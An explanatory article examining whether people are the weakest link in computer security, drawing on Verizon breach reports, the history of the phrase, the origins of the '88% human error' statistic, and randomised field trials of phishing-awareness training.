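# Are humans the weakest link in security? Whether openness to manipulation can be fixed or must be designed around

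## What does it mean to call people the weakest link in security?

"Humans are the weakest link" is a common saying in computer security. People who use it usually mean that an attacker who cannot break a system by technical means can instead deceive someone who works with it. Security staff, trainers and journalists have repeated it since about 2000, and researchers have objected to it for almost as long. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by the saying.

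In an invented case, Maria works in a firm's accounts department. Late one afternoon she gets an email that appears to come from the firm's IT desk and asks her to confirm her account before a mailbox upgrade. The link opens a page that looks exactly like the login page she uses every morning, and she types her password. The page sends it to an attacker and redirects Maria to her real inbox, so she notices nothing. That night the attacker logs in under her name and reads the firm's invoices.

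What happened to Maria is called phishing, in which an attacker sends a message, usually to make the recipient click a link, give up a password or send money. Phishing is one form of social engineering, which means getting into a system, or getting money or information, by deceiving or pressuring a person. Social engineering can be done by phone as well as by email. Two of the definitions of *social engineering* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, are narrower and cover only attempts to trick someone into revealing information such as a password. They would exclude the case of a clerk who wires money to a fraudster but reveals nothing, so the broader definition is more useful.

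In the saying, the chain stands for the firm's defences. A chain holds only as much as its weakest link, so strengthening any other link gains nothing. How well the metaphor fits depends on how the defences relate to one another. It fits when, for example, an attacker can get into Maria's firm either by deceiving her, which succeeds 20% of the time, or through a flaw in a server, which succeeds 5% of the time. If the two chances are independent and the attacker tries both, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%. Repairing the server completely only lowers that to 20%, while making Maria impossible to deceive lowers it to 5%.

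Now suppose the attacker needs both: Maria's password and then the flaw in the server. The chance falls to 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, though Maria is exactly as easy to deceive as before. Halving her chance of error now does the same good as halving the server's, and there is no longer much sense in calling either of them the weakest link. (The 1% also leans on independence. If Maria's password makes the server easier to attack, the true figure is higher.)

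### Where the phrase comes from

*In Defence of the Human Factor*, by the psychologist Ciarán Mc Mahon (2020), traces the saying that people are the weakest link in security to two books. The first he discusses is *Secrets and Lies*, in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) asked readers to imagine a computer system with flawless hardware, software and networking. Schneier argued that the system would still be insecure because it would have to deal with users, and people "often represent the weakest link in the security chain". He had once told consulting clients that he could protect their data almost perfectly. By 2000 he was telling them that the mathematics was fine and "the people are abysmal", although he was also critical of their computers and networks.

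The other book is *The Art of Deception*, by Kevin Mitnick and William Simon. Mitnick spent almost five years in prison after stealing source code from technology companies. Mitnick and Simon (2002) describe a homeowner who fits a pickproof lock to his front door and feels safe, until an intruder breaks a window. They conclude that "the human factor is truly security's weakest link". The example is odd because breaking a window deceives nobody. The human failing in the story is the false confidence of the person who bought the lock, which is a different sort of mistake from Maria's.

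The phrase was in use before either book. On 2 March 2000 Mitnick told a US Senate committee that companies were wasting millions on firewalls and encryption, because none of it dealt with the weakest link. In excerpts that the broadcaster PBS published as *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, he describes telephoning staff at the US tax and social security agencies to learn the name of the system he wanted and the commands they used on it. He then posed as a colleague with computer trouble until other employees ran the commands for him. He also talked someone at Motorola into sending him the software for a mobile phone in the time it took him to walk home from work. A year before the testimony, Adams and Sasse (1999) had used the same image in *Users Are Not the Enemy* to complain that hackers seemed to pay more attention to the human link than the designers of security systems did. Mc Mahon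 suspects that the phrase was common in physical security before any of this.

It is also unclear which people the phrase refers to. Mitnick told the senators that he meant those who "use, administer, operate and account for" computer systems, which includes IT staff. Mc Mahon thinks that most people who use the phrase now mean ordinary users and never the engineers who built the rest of the system. He doubts that the rest is any stronger, and points out that Apple issued about 20 security updates for recent versions of its iPhone software in 2019 alone. That count shows that the software needs constant repair, but judging whether it is weaker than the people using it requires knowing how attackers actually get in.

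British officials have not agreed on whether people are the weakest link. In March 2017, the National Cyber Security Centre asked practitioners to stop calling users the weakest link and to think of them as the strongest, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?* In December 2025, an official elsewhere in the British government wrote that "it's the human link that's exploited".

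### An older rule: fit the system to its users

Engineers had been thinking about fallible users for more than a century before Schneier's book, and they mostly drew conclusions about the system. Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on over a long period:

1. It must be impossible to break in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
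2. It must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without doing harm.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, and demand neither mental strain nor knowledge of a long series of rules.

Kerckhoffs remarked that everyone accepted the last three requirements and that the arguments were all about the first three, so ease of use was uncontroversial in 1883. But a French general had complained that the army had always lacked a cipher that was both easy and secure, and Kerckhoffs wondered whether, given the methods taught in military schools, such a cipher was like the philosopher's stone.

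Computer scientists arrived at a similar rule in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "psychological acceptability" among its design principles for protecting data. Under this principle, the interface should be easy enough that people apply the protection correctly by habit. The mechanism should also match users' existing idea of what they are trying to protect, because people who have to translate their aims into a very different language will make errors.

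The principle survives in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. Under its entry *Insufficient Psychological Acceptability*, a product has a weakness if its protection is so awkward that well-meaning users switch it off or work around it.

Encrypted email shows what happens when designers neglect the rule. When Sasse and Rashid (2021) reviewed the field in *Human Factors*, tools for encrypting email had existed for over 20 years, yet fewer than one email in a thousand was encrypted from sender to recipient. A 1999 experiment had already found that even motivated people with training could not use the software correctly. Sasse and Rashid conclude that such failures are mainly the fault of designers who ignored what Kerckhoffs, Saltzer and Schroeder had asked for.

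But this tradition doesn't fully answer Mitnick. Kerckhoffs was worried about soldiers working under pressure, and the 1975 principle is about honest mistakes. Neither deals with an opponent who sets out to mislead the user. Maria's login page was easy to use and matched her expectations, which is why a copy of it fooled her.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls people the weakest link may be making any of these claims, or all of them together:

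- **A claim of fact:** people figure in most breaches, in the sense that something a person did helped the attacker.
- **A claim about blame:** when someone's action lets an attacker in, that person is at fault and ought to have acted differently.
- **A claim about remedy:** effort should go into changing people, through training, reminders or discipline, ahead of changing the systems they use.

It is easy to confuse how often people are involved in breaches with whether raising their awareness would help. In *Why human behaviour is the real cyber battleground* (December 2025), the British official Rahman reports that around 80% of breaches involve some human element, a label that breach reports apply quite broadly, and concludes from this that a culture of awareness is "mission-critical". He may be right, but the figure alone doesn't support his conclusion, because it would be just as high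 if awareness campaigns achieved nothing.

The claim of fact can be true while the other two are false. *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* (Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich, 2001) describes a company where many office computers have no administrator account, so the IT staff often have to ask employees for their passwords. A hacker phones, claims to be from IT support, and asks for a password too. Every breach of this kind involves an employee. But the employee did what the company's own IT staff regularly ask for, so it is hard to say what they did wrong, and the obvious fix is to set up the missing accounts. Kerckhoffs reasoned similarly about cipher equipment. He wrote that if too many people held a secret device, any engagement in which one of them took part might compromise it, and that one could see this without suspecting anybody's honesty. His remedy was a cipher that did not depend on keeping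 the equipment secret.

People can also be at fault even if they play no part in most breaches and changing their behavior isn't the best remedy. Suppose an administrator at Maria's firm turns off a safeguard because it irritates him. He knows the rule against this is sensible, and following it would take him ten seconds a day. If an attacker then gets in, he is at fault on almost any view. But nearly all the firm's other breaches may have come through software flaws, with no help from anyone inside, and the firm may do better to remove the off switch than to lecture him. The first reader to comment on *Security Design* (Schneier, 2016), an essay against trying to "fix the user", likewise wrote that being unable to fix users does not mean that they are not at fault.

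Mitnick himself comes close to being an example of the claim about remedy. When a senator asked him how much hacking depended on manipulating people, he replied that most of his own had, but he thought that most hacking by others exploited flaws in operating systems and applications. He still called for extensive training, and he described the employees who needed it as potential victims. So he recommended changing people while doubting that they figured in most attacks and without blaming them. He is not a pure example, because he also wanted manufacturers to test their software properly and did not put training ahead of everything else. A purer case would be a small firm that runs a supplier's software and cannot alter it. Most of its breaches come through that software, but a few come through phone calls to new staff whom nobody has warned about such calls. An afternoon of instruction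 may then be the best thing the firm can buy, even though people are a minor cause of its breaches and have done nothing blameworthy.

The factual claim therefore needs an extra premise to support either blame or a remedy. Blaming the person requires showing that they could reasonably have acted otherwise, and recommending training requires showing that it works and is better value for money than redesign.

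People often assume that users are to blame without checking. Security staff at the telecoms company BT believed that a few careless "repeat offenders" were causing a rise in password resets. When Sasse and colleagues examined six months of helpdesk records, they found that 91.7% of the resets came from other employees. Those employees had forgotten or muddled their passwords without being deceived, so the figure is of little use for understanding phishing. But it does show how readily specialists blame carelessness for something that nearly the whole workforce does.

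Blame also has consequences, whether or not it is deserved. Schneier (2009), in *IT Security*, noted that British banks saved money by holding customers responsible for card fraud. Mc Mahon cites research on online fraud which found that blaming victims isolates them and makes it harder for them to warn others.

### Two positions on susceptibility

The dispute over the phrase rests on a more practical question about susceptibility, meaning how likely a person is to fall for deception or manipulation in a given situation.

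One position is that susceptibility is a weakness to correct. People fall for tricks because they have never heard of them, have slipped into bad habits, or are not paying attention, and an organisation can change all of that with teaching and practice. Mitnick's advice to the Senate and Rahman's culture of awareness both fit this view. Someone who holds it doesn't have to blame Maria, because ignorance is often innocent.

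The other position is that people will always be susceptible to manipulation, so designers have to work around it. Schneier, sixteen years after calling people abysmal, wanted security that works "given (or despite) what people do". Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson, who studied the methods of street hustlers, came to a similar view. Sasse and Rashid use terms from ergonomics to contrast "fitting the human to the task" with "fitting the task to the human". They prefer the second, and treat training as one option among several and never the first resort.

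Few people hold either position without qualification. In the same essay, Schneier called user education an important part of any corporate security programme and wrote that systems which need the user to do the right thing are "doomed to fail". The dispute is over how much susceptibility remains after an organisation has done what it reasonably can to reduce it, and whether that is enough for attackers to keep succeeding. The case for correction is good if training makes people much harder to deceive and the effect lasts, but weaker if informed and attentive people still fall for well-made deceptions. Even then, those who favour design must show that someone can build a system that stays secure after Maria has typed her password into the wrong page, at a price her firm will pay and without getting in the way of her work.

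## Do breach records show that people are the weakest link?

The factual claim, that people figure in most breaches, is the easiest of the three to check, and the usual evidence supports it. That evidence comes mainly from Verizon, a US telecoms company that publishes an annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers, helped to supply the records. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if someone unauthorised is known to have obtained data, and it found a human element in 62% of the breaches.

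### What Verizon counts

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gives the fullest definition of a breach with a human element. A person must have been a "gating factor", meaning that the attack could not have progressed unless someone at the organisation unintentionally did something, such as picking up the phone, clicking on an email or visiting a website. Verizon contrasts this with fully automated attacks. The report concedes that every breach involves people to some degree, and notes in a footnote that people wrote the vulnerable software. But the 62% doesn't include breaches where the only human contribution was a programmer writing the flaw or an administrator being slow to patch it.

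Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* also excludes malicious insiders from its 68% figure, which would have been 76% with them included. Verizon left them out because people cite the figure to argue for awareness training, which might prevent honest mistakes but is unlikely to stop someone who intends harm. That is sensible for readers deciding how to spend a training budget, but it means Verizon chose what to count with a particular remedy in mind.

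A year later, Verizon cut the 68% figure to 61% because analysts had filed some automated ransomware attacks under extortion, which counts as a social action. In the meantime, the training organisation SANS had cited the 68% in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) as a sign that "people represent the greatest risk to an organization". The share was 60% in the 2025 report and has since risen to 62%, a change Verizon considers too small to be worth analysing.

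As far as anyone can tell, much of the human element does not involve deception. The security firm DomainTools reproduces Verizon's breakdown for 2025, in which credential abuse (mostly the use of stolen passwords) appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions in 23%, errors in 14%, and employees running malicious software in 7%. The categories overlap, since a phishing message may yield the stolen password. In the 2026 data, social actions, which are Verizon's category for deception, manipulation and intimidation, appeared in 21% of breaches. So the records show someone being tricked or pressured in about one breach in five, a third of the headline figure. The true share is probably higher, because investigators sometimes cannot find out where a stolen password came from, and it may have come from a phishing message that nobody noticed.

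Verizon also reports the share of breaches in which attackers first got in by each method. These shares leave out breaches that began with staff errors or insider misuse, so they have a different base from the 62% and can't meaningfully be subtracted from it.

| First way in | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | about 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
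| Pretexting | not listed | 6% |

Pretexting is deception through a made-up story, usually in a live conversation by phone or message. Verizon listed it separately for the first time in 2026, which took some cases away from credential abuse. Under the old method credential abuse would have stood at 16%, still well down. (Attackers also use stolen passwords later in a breach, and counting every stage brings the figure up to 39%.)

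In the table, exploitation rose by 11 points, and the use of stolen passwords as a way in fell. Phishing did not change, and pretexting was about as common as the year before. These figures support only the second half of Verizon's claim, on its web page for the 2026 report, that hackers are moving "from tricking people to exploiting systems".

### AI and the discovery of software flaws

Most of the rise in exploitation happened too early to be credited to AI. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon had largely compiled the report before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that shook up the industry. By publication, Verizon was advising organisations to prepare for many patches as AI systems found more flaws.

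Defenders already had little spare capacity to repair software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws found in their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11. If AI finds flaws faster than firms can install the patches, software will account for a larger share of breaches and people for a smaller one, even if employees are as easy to fool as before. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before they ship a product, which would reduce software's share. Verizon has not yet measured that effect.

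### Where "88% of breaches" comes from

Vendors and journalists often say that human error causes 88% of data breaches, a much higher figure than Verizon's. It dates from September 2018 and comes from the investigations firm Kroll, which had obtained records from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Kroll attributed 2,124 of the past year's reports to human error and 292 to deliberate cyber incidents in a press release carried by Conventus Law (2018), which makes human error 88% of the combined 2,416.

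Most of these errors were ordinary. *Cock-ups, rather than conspiracies, top self-reported data breaches* (The Register, 2018) lists 447 reports of data emailed to the wrong recipient, 441 of data posted to the wrong recipient, and 438 of lost or stolen paperwork. Another 147 involved staff who had failed to use the bcc field. Kroll classed the 51 phishing reports as cyber incidents, so if Maria's firm had reported her case, Kroll would have counted it in the 12%. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how often attackers get in by deceiving people.

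The sample was also skewed towards health bodies, which filed 1,214 of the 3,156 reports. Unlike most organisations, they had a duty to report breaches that year. Kroll also compared only reports that specified a type of breach. The human errors make up 67% of all 3,156 reports.

Later accounts dropped the qualifications one at a time. Verdict's *UK Data Breaches* turned Kroll's counts into the statement that 88% "were the result of human error". Tessian's *Why Do People Make Mistakes?* (2019) cited Verdict in a footnote, but its main text dropped the "UK" and spoke of data breaches in general. (Tessian sold email security software, but it was arguing against calling people the weakest link.) In 2020 Tessian published another report, *The Psychology of Human Error*, with the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock. According to Treasury Today (2020), this was a survey of 2,000 workers in Britain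 and the US, and 43% had made a mistake with security consequences. Such a survey can't show what causes most breaches. Yet CISO MAG's *"Psychology of Human Error" Could Help Businesses Prevent Security Breaches* credited the 88% to the joint study, and Sjouwerman (2021), in *Stanford Research*, told customers of the training company KnowBe4 that about nine in ten breaches "are caused by your users". The figure was very probably still Kroll's count of misdirected letters and lost files, since Tessian had quoted it the year before.

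CybSafe, another firm, got a similar number from the same regulator's data by counting differently. *Almost All 2019 UK Data Breaches Were Caused By Human Error* (MacRae, 2020) reports that CybSafe attributed 90% of the breaches reported in 2019 to user mistakes and 45% to phishing. These add up to more than 100%, so CybSafe must have counted at least most phishing as user error. Kroll counted phishing separately from human error and still ended up near 90%, which is a reason to be wary of treating agreement between such figures as confirmation.

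The mishaps still matter. About 75% of breaches reported to the regulator in early 2025 were still non-cyber, according to Slaughter and May's *You've been warned* (2025), and they can do more harm to individuals than a cyberattack does. But preventing mishaps, for example by reminding people to check the address line, requires different measures from defending against impostors.

### Why a share of breaches does not measure weakness

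Even a perfect count of breaches would leave out how often attackers tried. In a hypothetical year, attackers send a million phishing messages to a group of firms, and 60 of the messages lead to a breach. They also attack 400 servers and break into 40. People then account for 60% of the breaches, although they failed about once in 16,700 attempts and the servers failed once in ten.

More generally, let attackers make *a* attempts on people, each with a chance *p* of success, and *b* attempts on software, each with a chance *q*. The expected human share is then roughly

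*ap* / (*ap* + *bq*).

The human share depends on *p*, which is how easy people are to deceive, and on the other three quantities. If the firms repaired every server, *q* would drop to zero and the human share would rise to 100%, though the staff were exactly as careful as before. Something like the reverse has happened in the real data. Verizon links the slight decline in the human element since 2022 to the growth of automated exploitation, and doesn't suggest that employees improved.

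The other difficulty is that a breach usually has several causes at once. Suppose the attacker who tricked Maria is after the firm's customer records, which are worth more than its invoices. To get them he needs four things:

1. Maria types her password into the fake page.
2. The firm's login accepts that password from a stranger's computer and asks for nothing else.
3. Her account can open the whole customer database, which her job doesn't require.
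4. No alert goes off when the account downloads the database at three in the morning.

If any one of these had been absent, the attacker would have left without the records. Verizon's definition correctly counts the breach as involving the human element, since the attack could not have progressed without Maria, but it also depended on the permissive login, the excessive access and the monitoring system's failure to raise an alert. If a hundred firms suffered this same breach, an analyst could truthfully report that people were involved in 100% of cases, and so were the other three failures. To decide which of the four to fix, the firm needs to know instead what each repair would cost and how reliably it would work. Cutting back Maria's access, for example, might take someone an afternoon.

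The second and third conditions are common. When Verizon looked at the year's prominent breaches of suppliers' cloud systems, a good number came down to insecure logins or to accounts with more access than they needed. In one dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on a rented cloud platform with multifactor authentication switched off. (Multifactor authentication means that the login asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.)

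Verizon's categories overlap in the same way. Suppliers and other third parties played a part in 48% of the 2026 breaches, and the human element played a part in 62%. For manufacturing firms, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives 61% for third parties and 56% for the human element. A manufacturer could apply the same reasoning that others apply to staff and conclude that its suppliers are the weakest link. Verizon came close to saying this in 2024, when it introduced the third-party figure under a heading about "the weakest links", by which it meant suppliers of insecure software.

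The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which Mc Mahon recommends, fits cases like Maria's better than the chain does. Reason set it out in a paper on mishaps in medicine. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Usually a hole in one slice has solid cheese behind it, but occasionally the holes line up and an accident passes through the whole stack. Maria's mistake is a hole in one slice, and the harm depends just as much on the holes in the other three.

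The Swiss cheese model fits security a little less well than it fits hospitals. In a hospital the holes mostly line up by bad luck, whereas an attacker looks for places where they already line up and can keep trying. Extra slices therefore reduce the risk less than multiplying independent probabilities would suggest, but that doesn't mean a single slice caused the breach.

### Which causes people are willing to name

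Mc Mahon also cites Adobe's Flash Player and Google's Android to show that the other links need constant repair. Flash sometimes needed three updates in a month, and Google's figures for May 2019 showed only 10.4% of Android devices on the latest version. He asks whether anyone would blame drivers for accidents if they had to repair their cars every fortnight. Verizon's later data support his point better than a count of updates does. Exploiting flaws is now the most common way for attackers to get in, and 89% of the organisations in one dataset had to patch flaws in how programs handle memory. In 1996, a hacker magazine explained how to exploit a common type of these memory flaws.

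To explain why people still blame the user, Mc Mahon borrows from Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti, who studied industrial accidents. They argued that investigators settle on causes that are acceptable to name. An acceptable cause belongs to an identifiable part of the system, can be corrected within the usual limits of time and money, and fits current ideas of what an explanation looks like. "An employee clicked on a link" meets all three criteria well, since the firm knows who the employee was and can quickly retrain or dismiss her. "Our login accepts stolen passwords" might take two years to fix, and the person who chose the login may be leading the investigation.

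This is plausible, but Mc Mahon offers no data on how breach investigators reach their conclusions, so we have a reason to suspect a bias but no estimate of its size. Verizon reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, so investigators do name technical causes. If there is a bias, it should show up mainly in cases like Maria's, where a person and a bad design were both necessary.

Kroll's press release seems to draw a conclusion that its data don't support. A managing director at the firm concluded that training staff, whether to follow procedures or to spot phishing, "offers the best return" for preventing data losses. The reports he had included 51 phishing cases but nothing about what training costs or whether it works. Experiments are needed to find that out.

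### What attackers' choices reveal

Someone who still thinks that people are the weakest link can answer that attackers have looked for the weakest link too, with their own money at stake. Oz Alashe, CybSafe's chief executive, says in BetaNews' *Human error to blame for eight out of 10 data breaches* (2022) that criminals often look for "the route of least resistance" and exploit employees. On this view, the formula above is misleading because it treats the number of attempts on people as an accident, when attackers send a million phishing messages because phishing is profitable.

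There is some evidence for this. Verizon argued in 2024 that phishing and pretexting did not need to become more sophisticated because they were already succeeding. Anthropic provided more direct evidence of what attackers want when it gave Verizon data on 793 users it had caught misusing its AI models for cyberattacks. Among the techniques these users sought help with for getting into a system, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation of software flaws. A low failure rate among recipients also offers little reassurance when each attempt costs almost nothing. If one message in 16,700 works, an attacker who sends 16,700 has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

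But anyone who treats attackers' choices as evidence of the weakest link also has to accept that evidence when the choices change. In the 2026 data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, compared with 22% that began with phishing or pretexting. These figures count successful attacks, not attempts, so they are an imperfect guide to what attackers prefer, but they don't suggest that attackers clearly favour targeting people.

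Maria's password is worth stealing only because the login system will accept it and her account gives access to so much. An attacker who chooses phishing is betting on the whole combination of person, login and account, so his success is evidence that the combination is weak. To find out how much of the weakness is Maria's, someone would have to change one part and keep the others the same, for instance by training half of a firm's staff while everyone uses the same login system.

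## Does training make people harder to deceive?

Several large organisations have let researchers run roughly that experiment, training employees chosen at random and sending everyone simulated phishing messages, which are harmless imitations used as a test. The researchers compare click rates, the share of recipients who click the link. Most of the trials look at embedded training, in which an employee who clicks immediately sees a page explaining the mistake and how to spot the next fake.

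In the large randomised trials, training changed average click rates by a percentage point or two, and not always downwards.

### The hospital trial

The largest trial ran for eight months in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,789 employees, whom the hospital randomly assigned to five groups of about 3,950. Every employee received one simulated phishing message a month, from a pool of ten. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson. It was either a page of tips or a set of questions and answers, and its content was either general or tailored to the message they had just fallen for. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

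On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. This is unlikely to be chance. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 14%. But the benefit is small next to the differences between messages, as a selection of them shows (the last column averages the four trained groups):

| Subject of the message | Untrained | Trained |
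|---|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login message by two-thirds but had almost no effect on clicks on the vacation policy message. Maria fell for a message about an account problem, the type that fooled the fewest people at the hospital. The two messages of this type each got clicks from under 2% of all recipients.

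The effect is small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Another reason is that embedded training reaches only those who click. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, so about 90% of people in the training groups began the second month without seeing any training. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

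The 1.7 points is therefore an average over people who had seen a lesson and people who had not. If about a third of the trained groups had seen one at a typical point in the trial, the effect on those people would be around five points. On this rough estimate, the lessons seem to have helped the people who saw them, but the employer's benefit across the trained groups was still only 1.7 points.

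The hospital also required everyone to take an annual online security course, much of it about social engineering. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. Earlier studies had found that scores on security quizzes rise after a course and fall back within months, so if the course worked, employees who had taken it recently should have clicked less. This finding is weaker than the one about embedded training because nobody was exempt from the course, and the data would look the same if its benefits lasted a full year without fading.

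### The choice of message

A security department can lower its click rate by sending simulated phishing messages that are easier to spot. Switching from the message about vacation policy to the one about a suspended account would have cut the hospital's rate from about 31% to 2%, even if no one had learned anything. Comparing click rates over time is therefore risky unless an untrained group receives the same messages or someone measures how hard each message is to spot.

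The standards agency NIST has proposed a measure called the Phish Scale. It rates a message on two things: how many visible clues could give it away, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious address, and how well its story fits the recipient's ordinary work. A message with few clues and a plausible story counts as hard. (AI-written messages may have no spelling mistakes to count, which could make the scale less useful.)

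Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the NIST Phish Scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Members of the firm's security staff rated how hard 19 phishing messages were to detect, and each employee received one of them. Of those sent an easy message, 7.0% clicked, compared with 8.7% for medium messages and 15.0% for hard ones.

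The firm had also divided its employees into three groups. One watched video lectures and took a quiz, another did the same and then practised on sample messages, and the third had no training until the study was over. Unlike the hospital's lessons, this training was compulsory and came before the test, so it reached people whether or not they had clicked on anything. The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and the untrained ones 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

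The paper's title slightly overstates this result. For compliance reasons, the firm could leave only a few people untrained, and 462 of them completed the study. The group was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from a click rate roughly 2 points lower to one 3.5 points higher. That range includes a benefit as large as the hospital's. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't distinguish a small one from none.

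There is also weak evidence that training helped with hard messages. It lowered clicks on them by nine to ten points relative to its effect on easy messages. Rozema and Davis describe the overall test of this pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. I would not rely on this result, because the pattern partly reflects trained staff clicking more on the easy messages, and at most about 170 untrained employees could have received a hard one. At the hospital, training did almost nothing to protect staff from the message that fooled the most people.

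### Lessons and reminders

In one trial, trained employees fell for more simulated phishing messages than untrained ones. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated messages. Half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of messages sent), compared with 3,087 times (5.2%) for the other half. The gap was proportionally larger for repeated clicking, with 801 employees in the trained half clicking on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

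Lain and colleagues suspect that the page made people feel protected. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them remembered the page, so this is a plausible guess at most. Reading the page was optional, and the researchers say they tested only this way of delivering training.

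A warning above the message did much better. Employees who saw a short banner saying the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, while an equally large group without the banner clicked 3,964 times. The comparison somewhat overstates the banner's effect, because the company put it only on the simulated messages, and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test.

Three years later, in a follow-up study titled *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective. They sent three simulated phishing messages in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who typed in their details saw a training page at once. Others got an email the next morning with no lesson, only a warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, with their manager in copy. A control group received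 neither.

The warning worked about as well as the lesson. Among employees who had fallen for at least one message, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. Getting both was no better than getting one. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists, and that the lesson's content adds little. This would also explain why the 15-month trial found no benefit, since its messages were about two months apart and a reminder may have worn off before the next one arrived.

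These percentages represent very few people, ten employees for the 7.9% and one for the 0.7%. The company also made people who failed twice take the training. The researchers found that this didn't help, but only about 20 people in the relevant group had failed twice, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

The interviews support the reminder explanation better than the percentages do. The researchers spoke to 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of the three messages. Almost none had read the training page, usually because they were busy or had realized at once that it was a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules and had clicked because they were working through a pile of email and not thinking about phishing. One interviewee thought the training page was a tool the IT department had built to protect staff from a real attack.

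If many people who click already know the rules, training should improve test scores more than behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found this pattern. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the average trained person did better than about 84% of untrained people. The effect was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, but 0.36 for behaviour. The confidence interval for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, which includes both no benefit and a large one. The studies cover many kinds of security training, and the team last searched for studies in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. The hospital trial and the other recent field studies came too late to be included.

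### Studies that found a benefit

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. The study followed just over 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner. In 2024 the companies sent more than 13,000 simulated messages, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to normal work. In January, before the compulsory training started, employees acted unsafely on 8.5% of the messages. The rate fell to 2.8% in August, when many people were on holiday, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

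This deserves some weight because the training was compulsory, and the 15-month trial had not tested compulsory training. But there was no untrained control group. The companies used 31 different messages, which fooled between 0% and 36% of people, so using less convincing messages later in the year could have produced the whole improvement. The workforce also changed during the year. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing trials publish a diagram of how many employees they assigned, followed up and analysed, so that readers can see who dropped out. Tóth and colleagues instead counted everyone who worked at the companies at any point in the year, so the 8.5% and the 4.2% come from slightly different groups of people.

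They also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one message never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. That figure is not evidence of learning, because it could be just as high if nobody learned anything. Employees acted unsafely on 5.1% of messages across the year. If every employee received ten messages and always had a 5.1% chance of falling for each, 78% of those who fell for at least one would fall for exactly one. In the 15-month trial, where half the staff got no training, 69% of those who clicked at all clicked only once.

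The compulsory courses may have halved the rate of unsafe actions, as the researchers believe, but the study's design can't separate the effect of the courses from that of the messages.

There is also some evidence for training in the hospital trial. Among employees given interactive lessons, those who had finished at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on later messages than those who had finished none. But employees chose whether to finish, and they completed only 16% to 24% of the interactive sessions, depending on the version. Those who answered every question in a security lesson during a workday may already have been more careful.

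Ho and colleagues reasonably reply that if finishing a lesson only picked out careful people, those who finished the plain page of tips should also have clicked less, and they did not. But finishing the plain page took only the press of a button, whereas the interactive version required an answer to every question, so it may have picked out a more careful group. The researchers leave the question open. Even if the lesson caused the whole 19% reduction and every employee finished it, a click rate of 10% would fall only to about 8%.

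### Why click-triggered training is hard to evaluate

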